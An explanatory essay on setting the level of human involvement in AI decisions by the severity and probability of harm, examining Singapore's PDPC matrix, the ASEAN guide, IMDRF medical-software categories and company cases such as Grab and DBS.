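# Setting the level of human involvement in AI decisions by the harm of a wrong recommendation

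## The question and its basic terms

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) to suggest products, score borrowers, propose diagnoses and allocate drivers to passengers. Each organisation must choose how much to involve people. A person can approve every output, supervise the system while it runs, or stay out altogether. One widely used method bases this choice on how severe the harm from a wrong output would be and how likely that harm is.

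An organisation cannot decide from an AI system's error rate alone what its staff should do, because some errors do more harm than others. An online shop's system might suggest the wrong shirt, and a hospital's system the wrong diagnosis. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) draws almost the same contrast in its *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), a voluntary guide for organisations that deploy AI at scale. Even if both systems are wrong five times in a hundred, the consequences differ. The shopper scrolls past the shirt, or buys it and sends it back, but the patient may undergo treatment for a disease she does not have while the real one advances. An employee who checked every shirt would probably cost the shop more than the bad suggestions do, whereas paying a doctor to check diagnoses is a small expense compared with the harm of a missed cancer.

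*When to Trust Robots with Decisions, and When Not To* charts decision problems by how predictable they are and how much harm each error does. A rising line, the "automation frontier", separates the problems fit for machines from those that people should keep. The more harm an error does, the more predictable the problem has to be before automation makes sense. Online advertising falls on the machine side because a badly chosen advertisement does little harm.

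### Three levels of human involvement

PDPC distinguishes three arrangements. Under human-in-the-loop, no decision takes effect until a person approves it. PDPC's example is a doctor who uses AI to find possible diagnoses and treatments for an unfamiliar condition, then makes the final choice herself. The system has to give her enough information to judge a suggestion, such as the factors behind it and their weights.

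Under human-over-the-loop, which many writers call human-on-the-loop, the system acts on its own while a person monitors it and can take over. In PDPC's example, a GPS navigation device plans a route and offers alternatives, and the driver can change the parameters during the trip, for instance because of congestion, without reprogramming the route.

In a human-out-of-the-loop approach, the system carries out its decisions without human oversight of their execution. One example is a recommendation engine that shows shoppers products based on their demographic and behavioural profiles. Another is airline software that forecasts demand and disruption and feeds the forecasts to a program that optimises the schedule. People are absent only from execution, so they can still monitor the system. Grab, a Singapore ride-hailing company that PDPC describes, allocates individual trips without human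 involvement but continuously reviews the model's performance.

The first two levels are easy to confuse because both involve a person near the decision. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish them by asking whether the process produces an outcome if the person does nothing. If it doesn't, the person is a gate, and the arrangement is human-in-the-loop. A person who can redirect a process that would run anyway is a switch. A mandatory sign-off is therefore a gate, even if it has become routine.

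PDPC's own GPS example is a mixed case. A driver who must pick one of several routes before setting off is a gate for that choice, and becomes a supervisor only once the trip is under way. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, also use route planning, to show how much the person's share of the decision can vary. The machine may present a single route to accept or reject, or several to choose from, or it may work out the plan with the driver, from the departure time to the number of stops. Chiodo and colleagues class the accept-or-reject version with mere monitoring, because the driver can stop the machine but cannot change its answer. Baum and Laux would call it human-in-the-loop if nothing happens without the driver's consent. Their test fits PDPC's definition, which requires an affirmative human act, but Chiodo and colleagues have a point that being able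 to reject one proposal gives the driver little control.

Forms of supervision also differ in which decisions they can affect. Someone who watches a dashboard may stop a decision before it takes effect. Baum and Laux point out that someone who reads the logs once a week can only change how the system treats later customers. They add a third form, in which people set limits in advance. For example, a car brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene, but a person may have set the sensitivity of the brakes beforehand.

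The terms for human involvement have no settled meanings. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace "human in the loop" to three separate traditions: aviation, where the person prevents unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions; and machine learning, where the person's responses help to train the model. The meaning of "over the loop" is even less settled. PDPC uses it to mean the same as "on the loop". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses it for the more remote role of setting objectives and reviewing aggregate performance, and keeps "on the loop" for live monitoring. Two companies can therefore both report a human over the loop and have quite different forms of oversight.

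### Most real systems mix the levels

The level of human involvement applies to a kind of decision, and one system usually makes several kinds. A travel insurer might let its software approve applications automatically (human out of the loop) but send every refusal to an employee (human in the loop). This protects applicants from wrong refusals, but no one catches wrong approvals, most of which cost the insurer money. An insurer more worried about fraud than about turning away honest customers might automate refusals and have employees review approvals instead.

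Suade Labs, one of the firms whose practice PDPC describes, sells software that helps financial institutions produce the reports regulators require. It keeps a human in the loop for the results, because interpreting them takes legal or policy knowledge and a wrong suggestion about compliance can be expensive. For tuning the model, it uses human-over-the-loop: the software is set by default to risk false alarms rather than missed problems, and people adjust this for customers with the opposite preference. Baum and Laux describe a vehicle that asks for confirmation before it changes lanes, chooses its own route around traffic unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency without asking. One person can also have more than one oversight role. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes a radiologist who works with a diagnostic system, overrides particular outputs and reports patterns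 of error to the people who oversee the whole system.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends layering human involvement by stakes, with individual approval reserved for transactions above a set value or for vulnerable people. Asking whether a human oversees the whole system is therefore usually too coarse to be useful, and an organisation has to list the system's decisions before it can set the level of involvement for each.

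### Error, decision, harm and risk

Discussions of AI mistakes tend to conflate wrong recommendations, decisions, harm and risk. If a system reads a scan and reports no tumour where there is one, that report is a wrong recommendation, whether or not anyone acts on it. The decision is the doctor's choice to send the patient home. Harm is the damage that follows, in this case a tumour that grows untreated for half a year. Risk combines the severity of possible harm with its probability across many future patients, where probability means the chance that an output is wrong, that someone acts on it, and that damage results.

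A machine error, a bad decision and harm to the patient don't always occur together. If the doctor distrusts the incorrect report and orders a biopsy, the machine has made an error but she hasn't made a bad decision. If she accepts the report but has already booked a second scan for the following week, her decision is bad but may cause very little harm. A doctor who overrules a correct report can hurt a patient without any machine error.

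The number of wrong outputs can differ greatly from the number of wrong decisions. In the earlier example, the shop and the hospital each had 50 wrong outputs in 1,000. Suppose that customers buy one in fifty of the wrong shirts, and that doctors act on half of the wrong diagnoses. The shop then has one unwanted purchase per 1,000 suggestions, and the hospital has 25 mistaken decisions per 1,000 diagnoses. The figures are invented, but they show that two systems with the same error rate can have a 25-fold difference in wrong decisions, even before accounting for how bad each wrong decision is.

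PDPC rightly ties harm to the decision that an organisation makes about someone, but its worked example of an online food retailer confuses severity with probability. It rates the *severity* of a wrong suggestion as low because customers decide for themselves whether to buy. Their freedom to decline should make bad purchases less likely, but it does not reduce the harm to a customer who buys something that makes her ill.

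### When a recommendation settles the matter

How much the freedom to decline a recommendation protects someone depends on who has that freedom. Fabbri and Salgado's *Categorizing Algorithmic Recommendations* distinguishes three parties: the system that produces the recommendation, the agent who decides whether to follow it, and the "patient" who bears the consequences. When the agent and patient are the same person, as when someone picks a video from a list of suggestions, the output can influence that person but cannot compel them. When they are different people, the system supports one person's decision about another, as when a judge consults a score for the likelihood of reoffending before passing sentence. When no human agent decides whether to follow the recommendation, it has become an automated decision.

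The same content can fall into any of these places. A runner's wearable and an anaesthetised patient's monitor may both give advice about heart rate, but the runner can ignore the advice, while a surgeon decides for the patient. Fabbri and Salgado use the British school-leaving grades of 2020 as their example of a complete shift to automation. After the pandemic stopped the examinations, an algorithm assigned A-level grades, which govern university admission, without mediation by teachers or schools. The algorithm proved biased, and the grades were withdrawn.

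A harder case arises when a human formally makes the decision but follows the machine nearly every time. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered one in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, automatically computes the probability that a person will meet payment commitments, and banks use the figure when they consider a loan. EU data protection law restricts certain automated decisions. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, lists the three conditions: there must be a decision about an individual, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or otherwise significant effects. The dispute was over whether a score is a decision at all, since one could say that SCHUFA only supplies information and the bank decides.

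The CJEU rejected that reading for cases in which the lender draws strongly on the score. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reports that the judges noted that an insufficient score led to refusal "in almost all cases" and saw a gap in legal protection if only the bank's act counted. They took the factual claim from the German court that referred the case, so the judgment is not an independent finding about how loan officers behave.

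Fabbri and Salgado's scheme, if applied using the organisation chart, would classify a bank with a loan officer as using decision support. The judgment suggests also looking at how often the officer departs from the score. That rate needs careful interpretation, since an officer who nearly always agrees with an accurate system may be doing the job well. The officer's decisions are most informative when the system's output is wrong.

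### Why not always involve a person?

Human review is the safe policy for some decisions, but reviewing every decision costs money, takes time and becomes impossible at high volume. Grab told PDPC that it makes over 5,000 trip allocations a minute. If each took a reviewer ten seconds, the company would need more than 800 people at work at any moment, and passengers would wait longer for a result that seldom matters much. PDPC adds that a human in the loop is unfeasible in high-speed financial trading and impractical in driverless vehicles. People who approve a long run of mostly correct outputs also tend to stop reading them, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, weakens their review further. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) argues that an approval step people pass as a matter of routine provides no oversight at all.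 That may be too strong for a reviewer who still stops the occasional glaring mistake, but an organisation that has its reviewers check everything will have less of their attention for the decisions that could do serious harm.

### Where the idea comes from

The question of which level to choose predates current AI. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) aimed to give designers an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They divided a system's work into four types: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. In a hospital, these might be taking a scan, marking a suspicious area, selecting a treatment, and running the pump that delivers the drug. Each type can have its own level of automation, from low to high.

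Levels 5 and 6 on that scale show the difference between the gate and the switch. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto the suggestion before carrying it out. Baum and Laux object that the numbering makes this look like just another step, even though the human's silence counts as refusal at level 5 and consent at level 6.

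The costs of outcomes are a secondary criterion in the model. According to the summary in *An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI*, a designer first picks a level and considers how it will affect the mental workload, situational awareness, complacency and skill loss of the people who work with the machine. The designer adjusts the level until those effects are acceptable, and then considers the reliability of the automation and the costs of decision or action outcomes. The designer repeats this procedure for each of the four types.

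Later frameworks written for AI give risk more prominence. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) matches its models of oversight to the level of risk that a system's decisions pose. PDPC had already made the severity and probability of harm the two axes of its matrix. Only a footnote covers whether human involvement is "operationally feasible or meaningful", a question close to the one Parasuraman and colleagues started with.

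## Singapore's matrix of probability and severity

PDPC's matrix is one step in a longer procedure that a company works through before it deploys an AI system and repeats while the system is in use. PDPC released the first edition of its framework in January 2019 and the second in January 2020, both at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. Neither edition is meant for companies whose off-the-shelf software gains an AI feature in an update. The framework is voluntary, and companies that follow it must still comply with existing law. Singapore released a separate framework for AI agents in January 2026 and expanded it in May, according to Computer Weekly, a trade publication.

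### From commercial objective to review

A company first states what it wants from AI. PDPC's examples are more consistent decisions, lower costs, and new features that give consumers more choice. The company then weighs this objective against the risks of using AI in the decision. If the cost of using AI ethically exceeds the expected benefits, PDPC advises the company to consider a solution without AI.

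A company's values guide this weighing, and they may reflect the norms of the places where it operates. For example, a gaming advertisement may be acceptable in one country but not in another. Risks also vary within a country. PDPC suggests that promoting products in an online mall or automatically approving travel insurance may put people at less risk than offering algorithmic trading to sophisticated investors. A company may depart from its own values, but it should do so consciously and write down why. PDPC describes the method as an aid to setting a company's "risk appetite" and offers no formula, so it presumably expects companies to reach different answers about similar systems.

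Some risks appear only when many people use the same system. If enough investors follow one stock-recommendation algorithm, they may all buy or sell at the same time and make the market more volatile, even if each recommendation was sensible for the person who received it. PDPC raises this problem before it introduces the matrix. The matrix does not account for it well, because its axes measure the harm a decision does to the individual or organisation it concerns.

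The matrix has severity of harm on the vertical axis and probability of harm on the horizontal axis, each rated low or high, which makes four cells. The company decides which cell its use of AI belongs in and then chooses one of the three levels of human involvement. PDPC's first edition covered only harm to individuals. The second edition added harm to organisations, which matters for firms that sell AI to other businesses.

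Finally, the company records its reasoning in a risk impact assessment, prepares a plan in case its precautions fail, and reviews both periodically. The record is useful when a customer, another business or a regulator challenges a decision. PDPC treats the procedure as continuous, so a company may have to change its chosen level of human involvement when the system, the company's customers or social norms change.

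### The online food shop

PDPC works through one example, in which an online shop wants to fully automate its food recommendations using each customer's browsing and purchase history. The shop's commercial objective is operational efficiency.

The shop has to decide what would count as harm. PDPC suggests a recommendation that does not address the customer's perceived needs, such as breakfast cereal for someone who never eats breakfast. It considers the severity of such a mistake low, because customers decide for themselves whether to buy. The probability may be high or low, depending on how well the system works. Because severity is low, PDPC concludes that the assessment points to human-out-of-the-loop. The shop then reviews this choice regularly. (The 2019 version illustrated the review with a system that kept promoting sugary drinks to certain customers, an illustration that PDPC dropped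 from the 2020 version.)

Probability doesn't affect the result here, because both low-severity cells lead to the same level of human involvement. The shop therefore doesn't need to know whether its recommendations are good or bad, and it never finds out. That seems right if the worst outcome is a suggestion nobody wanted, since paying an employee to screen the suggestions would prevent very little harm.

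But the assessment depends almost entirely on how the shop defines harm. If the shop had instead considered a customer with a nut allergy who buys a recommended snack without reading the label, severity would be high, and the shop would need to know how often this happens and what to do about it. PDPC's example gives no guidance on either question. PDPC calls the example simple, with "bright-line norms and values", and invites organisations to try the method on harder cases.

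### Factors outside the matrix

In the 2019 edition, the matrix alone determined the level of human involvement. PDPC told organisations to use it to assess a decision's effect on the individual and to identify the required level "on that basis". In the second edition, a year later, PDPC was more cautious. It called probability and severity "generally two of the more important factors" and listed three others in a footnote: the nature of the harm (physical or intangible); its reversibility and the person's ability to obtain recourse; and whether involving a human is feasible or meaningful.

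The nature and reversibility of harm are arguably already part of the severity axis. A bank that wrongly refuses a loan does less harm if it corrects the mistake the next day than if the applicant loses a house over it. A company that has lowered its severity rating because a harm is reversible should not count reversibility again as a reason to automate.

The feasibility of human involvement does not affect how much harm a wrong decision does. Mistakes can be very serious in high-speed trading and driverless vehicles, where PDPC considers human-in-the-loop unworkable. Instead of going ahead without people, a company could slow the process down, restrict what the system may do, or wait to automate the decision until the system is more reliable.

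A separate rule for safety-critical systems deals with some of these cases. PDPC considers it prudent for an organisation to let a person take control of such a system, and to have the system give that person enough information to make meaningful decisions. Where human control is impossible, the system should be able to shut down safely. A driverless car would therefore need at least a person who can take the wheel (human-over-the-loop) or a way to pull over safely by itself, wherever it falls in the matrix.

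PDPC doesn't define "safety-critical", however, and it weakened the rule between editions. In 2019 organisations "should ensure" that a person could assume control, whereas in 2020 it "would be prudent" to do so. For such systems, the World Economic Forum's *Companion to the Model AI Governance Framework* (2020), a self-assessment guide for companies that use the framework, suggests designing the model to flag decisions about which it is very unsure and pass them to a person, for instance when the input lies outside the range of the training data. This would not catch errors that the model makes with confidence.

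### How companies have chosen a level

PDPC has published several companies' own accounts of how they chose a level of human involvement, to show its framework in practice. Grab, Suade Labs and DBS, the three most relevant here, do not disclose how many errors got through under their chosen arrangements.

Grab's model matches drivers with passengers partly by drivers' preferences, such as the kinds of trip they like or where they want to start and end the day. The company chose human-out-of-the-loop partly because there are so many allocations and partly because a poor one often does "little or no harm to life". Both reasons favour automation, so the case does not show what Grab would have done if they had conflicted. Harm to life is also a narrow test for a system that distributes paid work. A driver who keeps getting bad trips loses income, and no single allocation would reveal the pattern.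 Grab's continuous review of the model might catch it, but only if the company looks at drivers' earnings as well as cancelled trips.

Only one of Suade Labs' reasons for keeping a human in the loop fits the matrix. The harm from wrong compliance advice is a matter of severity. The other reason, the need for legal or policy knowledge, suggests that a person will improve the decision, which the matrix doesn't consider. Suade gives no estimate of how often its software is wrong, so it seems to have decided without the probability axis. It chose human-over-the-loop for tuning because user research had shown that customers differ over false alarms, which has even less to do with the matrix.

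DBS, a Singapore bank, is the only one of the three that says it considered the matrix. According to PDPC's *Compendium of Use Cases*, a collection of company examples, the bank's older, non-AI system for detecting money laundering raised many false alarms, which staff had to review by hand. DBS therefore built a model to filter the alerts by estimating how likely each one is to be false. Staff now review all alerts except those rated very likely to be false, and alerts with a high risk rating get a detailed review.

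Before relying on the filter, DBS trained its model on about 8,000 alerts from one year and tested it on about 4,500 others from a six-month period. It then ran the model alongside the existing system for four months, covering roughly 4,600 more alerts. The bank tracks the model's metrics monthly, and its machine learning team reviews the model every six months.

DBS calls this arrangement human-over-the-loop because the model identifies suspicious transactions while staff can intervene. However, staff review only some of the alerts, because the model alone dismisses those it classifies as false with high confidence. The worst mistake, dismissing an alert about real money laundering, can therefore happen without human review. Monthly metrics may not reveal it either, unless someone checks a sample of the dismissed alerts, which DBS does not mention doing. DBS also does not disclose the confidence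 threshold or the cell of the matrix in which it placed the system. It has a good reason to withhold some of this information, since criminals could use details of the surveillance to avoid detection, but other banks cannot use the case to set their own thresholds.

Two other companies in the compendium chose more human involvement, though neither explains its choice with an estimate of probability. HSBC, another bank, generally keeps a human in the loop for all its AI systems, citing its large customer base and strong regulatory scrutiny. For loans, a model scores each application, and staff decide after also considering the applicant's debts, income and credit history. MSD, a pharmaceutical company, uses AI to predict which employees are likely to leave. The model may flag employees but not act on behalf of managers or the human resources team, because an inaccurate prediction could lead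 to unfair treatment.

### The missing cut-offs and the high-severity row

PDPC does not specify the point at which severity or probability counts as high. It leaves this to each sector because a hospital and a clothing store worry about different harms, which is sensible. But two hospitals could place the same diagnostic system in different cells, and the framework gives no way to decide which is right. Vague categories are a common fault of risk matrices, and this one has only two on each axis.

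A bigger problem is that PDPC works through only the low-severity case. Its example of the doctor who makes the final diagnosis suggests that a person should decide when severity is high, but PDPC does not derive that from the matrix. The hardest cell is high severity and low probability, which would contain a very reliable system whose rare mistakes can kill someone. In the food shop example, low severity settles the matter whatever the probability. If high severity does the same, a person must approve every output of even the most reliable system, and probability never affects the result. If low probability can make up for high severity, a company has to know how low the probability must be, and PDPC gives no figure or rule for working one out.

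The World Economic Forum's companion guide takes a different approach, recommending human-in-the-loop where human judgement can significantly improve the decision, as in pricing bids for commodities worth millions of dollars, or where the decision requires subjective judgement. It recommends human-out-of-the-loop where reviewing every output is impractical, as with a retailer's daily restocking, provided the company can explain the decisions simply to the people they affect. For human-over-the-loop, it suggests that staff review results that fall below a confidence threshold, as they do at DBS.

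This is an improvement in that a company has to ask whether a person would make the decision better. But the guide doesn't fill the gaps in the matrix. It gives no value for the confidence threshold and no cut-offs for severity or probability. Its test for human-out-of-the-loop is also dangerous on its own, because a system that makes millions of harmful decisions would pass it as easily as one that restocks shelves. Companies are supposed to have assessed the harm beforehand, but the guide doesn't explain how a finding of serious harm should limit their choice.

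The guide also lists risk appetite, user experience and operating cost as considerations. Its example of risk appetite undermines the matrix's assumption that human involvement protects against harm, because the intervention may itself cause harm. Interrupting a company's transaction can have more serious consequences than interrupting a shopper's, for instance if it stops a payroll. For this reason, Callsign, an identity-verification firm, suggests in PDPC's compendium that a bank may want less human intervention for corporate customers. The bank has to compare the damage from a fraudulent payment with the damage from blocking a genuine one, and a single severity rating cannot express both.

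The compendium also contains a simplified picture of the method, which replaces the two axes with one scale from low to high. Human-out-of-the-loop is at the low end, human-over-the-loop in the middle and human-in-the-loop at the high end. Averaging severity and probability might put the difficult cell, where severity is high and probability is low, in the middle, but it would also call for a supervisor where severity is low and probability is high. PDPC's food shop has no supervisor even if its recommendations are usually wrong.

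### The ASEAN version

The voluntary *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN, 2024) reproduces Singapore's matrix and adds three levels of risk. Systems with low severity and low probability of harm are minimal risk and may run with little human intervention. Medium-risk systems need either full or supervisory human control, depending on the system and the industry. Systems with high severity "and/or" high probability of harm are high risk, and humans should control them closely.

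Taken literally, the "and/or" does answer the question that PDPC left open, but it creates a conflict elsewhere.

| Severity | Probability | PDPC | ASEAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Human-out-of-the-loop | Minimal risk, little intervention |
| Low | High | Human-out-of-the-loop | High risk, close human control |
| High | Low | No verdict | High risk, close human control |
| High | High | No verdict | High risk, human-in-the-loop |

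A food shop with a poor recommendation system would be high risk under ASEAN's wording, although ASEAN uses product recommendations as its example of human-out-of-the-loop. The wording also leaves no cell for medium risk, which would make sense if the axes had a middle value, but they have only low and high. ASEAN probably did not intend either result. Its clearest instruction covers only systems with both high severity and high probability, which should generally have a human in the loop. A company with a reliable but dangerous system therefore knows that it needs close human control, but not whether that means approving every decision or supervising the system.

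ASEAN's guide is more helpful about what to consider when rating harm. It mentions effects on people's lives and livelihoods, market integrity and privacy, and how lasting or reversible the damage would be. The Grab drivers' earnings would count as livelihoods. The guide also includes the number of people the system could affect, which lets a company consider the herd behaviour that PDPC's matrix misses, and it recommends special attention to vulnerable groups. But it lists reversibility both as part of severity or probability and as an additional factor, so a company that followed the guide exactly could count it twice.

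ASEAN still sets no cut-offs, though it expects the threshold for severity to be lower in healthcare than in online shopping. In its assessment template, adapted from Singapore's self-assessment guide, developers and deployers describe the probability and severity of harm in their own words and then name the appropriate level of human involvement. The template has no scores and no rule for deriving that level from the probability and severity.

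One government example in ASEAN's guide uses criteria that a product team could apply without estimating anything. Singapore's National AI Office, which advises public-sector teams that build products on large language models, treats tools that retrieve factual information as riskier than productivity and language tools, and products for people outside the organisation as riskier than internal ones. Two teams would probably agree on whether a chatbot is open to the public, even if they disagreed about how severe its mistakes could be. But the office uses these criteria to choose precautions, such as testing a public product against hostile prompts, and ASEAN does not describe how the criteria would determine the level of human involvement.

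## Judging how severe a wrong recommendation is

Severity is how bad the harm is if it occurs. An organisation that uses PDPC's matrix has to work out for itself what makes one mistake worse than another. The main considerations are the kind and size of the harm, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible, what recourse the affected people have, how many of them there are, and how vulnerable they are.

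### The components of severity

Harm may be physical, as when a patient takes the wrong dose of a drug, or financial, as when a customer buys insurance that doesn't cover her. It may also be psychological. *Transparenz und Nachvollziehbarkeit algorithmenbasierter Entscheidungsprozesse* (Krafft and Zweig, 2019), a report for Germany's federation of consumer organisations, describes a Canadian company's test for the early signs of Alzheimer's and other neurological diseases. The company had trained its software on native English speakers with a particular dialect, and the software came to treat short pauses before an answer as a sign of illness. People less fluent in English also pause, so some of them got a false positive. Someone who hears that she may have Alzheimer's will be frightened even if a doctor later rules it out.

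A person can also lose a right or an opportunity. If screening software rejects the best candidate for a job, she loses the salary and career she would otherwise have had. PDPC distinguishes only between physical and intangible harm, which puts that loss in the same class as brief embarrassment.

Size is the amount of harm of a given kind. Because of a wrong credit score, one borrower may pay a slightly higher interest rate, while another may be unable to build the house he was planning. Duration matters separately from size. If a bank's software freezes an account by mistake, an hour's interruption is a nuisance, but after a month the customer may have missed her rent.

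Reversibility is whether someone can undo a decision's effects, and how much effort or money that would take. A bank can unfreeze an account in a minute, but it can't undo an eviction caused by the freeze. *How to regulate algorithmic decision-making*, by Krafft, Zweig and König, gives the example of breast cancer detection software, where a false positive could lead to a mastectomy for a healthy woman.

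Recourse is easy to confuse with reversibility. The woman can sue the hospital, so she has recourse even though the harm is irreversible. A shopper may have no way to claim a refund, even if the shop could easily pay it. According to Krafft and Zweig, software already checks income tax returns in some German states. Taxpayers there can't take their return to a competing tax office, but they can object, and a human official then reassesses the case. Recourse helps only people who notice the mistake and can wait for the correction, so a company shouldn't lower its severity rating just because it has a complaints form.

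The number of people affected matters because, as Krafft and colleagues point out, marginal harm to each person can add up to significant harm if there are enough of them. But a company has to be careful not to count them twice. A false flood warning that empties a town harms thousands of people through one decision, so the number of people is part of how severe that mistake is. A thousand bad suggestions to a thousand shoppers are separate mistakes, which the company already counts when it estimates how often the system is wrong.

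The same mistake does more harm to vulnerable people. A €200 billing error annoys a well-paid customer but may leave someone on benefits without food. PDPC suggests that organisations identify who is most vulnerable to a system's decisions and how to get feedback from the people it affects.

Some governments, such as Canada's, turn factors like these into a scored questionnaire, but PDPC has no rule for combining them. Averaging them would be a mistake, because an error that kills one healthy adult would score low for the number of people affected and for their vulnerability, and might be rated moderate. It seems safer to start from the kind and size of the harm and let the other components raise the rating. They should lower it only if the company has evidence that they reduce the harm, such as records showing that it usually corrects mistakes before they do damage.

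### Harm that appears only at group level

Some harm, such as the herding that PDPC's stock-recommendation algorithm could cause, isn't visible in any single decision. Suppose the algorithm advises its users to sell a share once the price has fallen by 5%, to limit their losses. That may be sensible advice for one investor, whose sale hardly moves the price. But if 50,000 investors get the same advice on the same morning, their sales push the price down further, which may trigger more advice to sell. Many of them end up selling for much less than the price at which they were advised to sell, and people who never used the algorithm lose money too.

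An assessor who considered a trading algorithm's recommendations one at a time would rate the severity of each as low, and a reviewer who had to approve each one would probably let them all through. Human-in-the-loop therefore offers little protection here, even though it is the highest level of involvement. Somebody has to watch the total volume of trades the algorithm causes and be able to limit it.

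Krafft and Zweig allow for such cases by defining potential damage as the sum of all individual harms plus a possible harm to society that can grow out of proportion to them. Their example is airline seating. In a survey of passengers, 35% of Ryanair customers who did not pay extra for a seat sat apart from their group, compared with an average of 18% across airlines. The harm to each passenger was small, mostly annoyance, and asking passengers about it would not have revealed the danger in an evacuation. A study by the Royal Aeronautical Society found that separated families move towards each other, sometimes against the flow to the exits, and can delay everyone's escape.

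### Harm to the person and harm to the organisation

When a bank refuses a loan, PDPC's severity axis measures the harm to the applicant. PDPC treats damage to the bank's commercial reputation as a different type of risk, but companies often combine the two in one score.

Mastercard gives each proposed AI project an initial risk score. According to PDPC, the score reflects several factors, including the project's alignment with corporate initiatives, the types and sources of data, and the impact on individuals. High-risk projects go to a governance council, while low-risk projects proceed without its review. PDPC doesn't report how Mastercard weights the factors, so its score may well be sound, but averaging such factors can hide a severe harm. For example, a company might rate these three factors from 1 (safe) to 5 (dangerous) and review only projects that average 3 or more. A project that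 suited the company's strategy (1), used good data (1) and could ruin people's lives (5) would average 2.3 and not be reviewed.

A mixed score can also give the right rating for the wrong reason. *AI and Human Oversight* rates the consequence of a wrong decision as high for a system that recommends whether a bank should approve loans, citing financial losses, regulatory penalties, reputational damage and breaches of fair-lending rules. Only the last has much to do with the applicant, and even that is presented as a violation by the bank. The high rating is reasonable, but a bank that reasoned this way would worry mainly about approving bad borrowers, because wrongly refusing a borrower costs the bank only some interest, even though the borrower may lose a home.

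A company can avoid this by rating harm to itself separately from harm to others. It may add human review to protect itself, but a low rating for its own losses doesn't justify removing review that protects others.

### Two scales that include the influence of the output

A wrong output does more damage if people have to rely on it. Two published scales rate this reliance on a separate axis from severity. This is cleaner than PDPC's food shop example, which lowered the severity rating itself because the customer was free to decline.

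*Software as a Medical Device* (2014), by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators, covers software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a physical device. It sorts this software into four categories, of which IV has the greatest impact on patients or public health.

| Patient's situation or condition | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives clinical management | Output informs clinical management |
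|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

A condition is critical if accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or other serious deterioration. In a serious condition, accuracy still matters, for example to avoid an unnecessary biopsy, but there is usually time to notice a mistake. The columns depend on how the software's output is used. Clinicians act on a diagnosis immediately or soon. Software that drives clinical management helps with diagnosis or treatment, or guides the next step. Software that only informs triggers no near-term action.

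IMDRF puts software that diagnoses whether a skin lesion is malignant in category IV. Software for the same disease falls to category III if it only takes pictures and tracks growth to supplement the other information a clinician uses.

Krafft and Zweig's scale sorts algorithmic decisions in general into five classes. One axis is the potential damage from wrong decisions, and the other is the possibility of re-evaluation by another provider or a human. Product recommendations are at the safe end of both, since a dissatisfied customer can go to another shop. Krafft and colleagues later replaced the second axis with the scope for "agency loss", the gap between how a system behaves and how the people it affects could legitimately expect it to behave. This scope is greater if people can't switch to another system or judge the output for themselves, or if the system is fully automated or complex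 enough to behave unpredictably.

| Class | Potential harm | Scope for agency loss | Example | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Negligible | Highly unlikely | Choosing clothes for a customer | Little or no regulation |
| 1 | Negligible singly, but adds up | Some | Search-engine advertisements | Basic disclosure and testing from outside |
| 2 | Significant | Notable | Selecting job applicants | Checks on the system's objectives |
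| 3 | Severe | Notable | Detecting breast cancer | Full audit and traceable decisions |
| 4 | Intolerable | Considerable | Lethal autonomous weapons, a disputed case | No use |

Cancer software belongs near the top of both scales, but for different reasons. IMDRF considers how directly the output leads to treatment, so the rating falls if a doctor weighs the output alongside other evidence. Krafft and colleagues consider the patient, who usually can't tell whether a scan result is right, so a doctor's involvement reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

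Neither scale gives the level of human involvement directly, and using them to set it creates two problems. First, Krafft and colleagues count full automation as a source of risk, so a company that assumes human review will get a lower rating, which it may then take as a reason to drop the review. It should rate the system as if nobody checked the output. Second, a company may count people's reliance on the output twice. The IMDRF categories already include that reliance, which also affects the chance that a mistake leads to harm, so a company that uses a category as its severity rating shouldn't count reliance again under probability.

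IMDRF's categories also depend on the manufacturer's statement of what the software is for. As the SCHUFA case showed, people may follow an output nearly every time even if it is officially only an aid. The distinction between treating and aiding treatment also has odd results. IMDRF's examples place an app that plays sounds to relieve tinnitus in category III, because it treats the condition, and a program that calculates insulin doses for diabetics in category II, because it only aids treatment. Most people would worry more about a mistake in the insulin dose. IMDRF (2025) has since published longer guidance, with examples that link particular features of medical software to risk.

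### Typical or worst credible harm

The insulin program also raises the question of whether to rate a mistake by the harm it usually does or by the worst harm it could credibly do. IMDRF justifies category II partly by saying that the condition is not normally time-critical. That is true of diabetes on an ordinary day, but a large overdose of insulin can kill within hours.

IMDRF does assume the worst case in other respects. Software used for several conditions gets the highest category that any of them would require. If lay people use software for a serious condition without professional support, IMDRF treats the condition as critical, so the insulin program would move up to category III if patients used it alone.

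The choice can change the cell of PDPC's matrix. PDPC rates the food shop's typical mistake, an unwanted suggestion, and not the worst credible one, a severe allergic reaction. Suppose that the shop makes 100,000 recommendations, of which 5,000 are unsuitable and one leads to such a reaction. (The figures are invented.)

| Harm the shop rates | Severity | Probability | Result under PDPC's matrix |
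|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted suggestion | Low | 5,000 in 100,000 | Human-out-of-the-loop |
| Severe allergic reaction | High | 1 in 100,000 | No verdict |

The shop can reasonably use either row, but it must not combine the severity of one with the probability of the other. If it paired the allergic reaction with the 5% error rate, it would conclude that its system often does serious harm, and might pay staff to approve every suggestion. Pairing the unwanted suggestion with the one-in-100,000 figure would make the system look almost perfect.

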